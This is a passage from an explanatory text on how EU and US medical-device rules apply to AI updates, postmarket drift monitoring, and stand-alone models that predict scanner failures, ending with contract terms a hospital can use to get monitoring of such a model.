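In the European Union, the manufacturer must decide whether an update is a "significant change", which can require a new assessment. Hellmeier and colleagues suggested in 2024 that limited fine-tuning might be possible without recertification, but called for clearer guidance on where the limit lies. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must also monitor a device after sale. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* recommends drift detectors as one way to meet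 this duty. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which can include AI in medical devices, once those provisions apply.

These medical-device rules probably do not cover a separate program that only predicts equipment failure. US and EU law define a medical device mainly by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. Warning a maintenance department that a tube may fail soon is not a medical purpose, even if the failure would delay patients' scans.

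A model's regulatory status can change if it is part of the scanner. For example, if the scanner's software reduced the tube current whenever the model predicted overheating, a wrong prediction could affect image quality, and the manufacturer would have to assess a new version of the model as a change to a medical device. Programs that run on the manufacturer's servers and only advise its engineers are an intermediate case, and their status may depend on the manufacturer's stated purpose for them.

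A hospital that buys a stand-alone maintenance model cannot assume that a regulator requires anyone to monitor it. The hospital can ask for monitoring in the contract, including notice of every new version and access to the stored predictions, so that its own staff can compare the predictions with the repair records.
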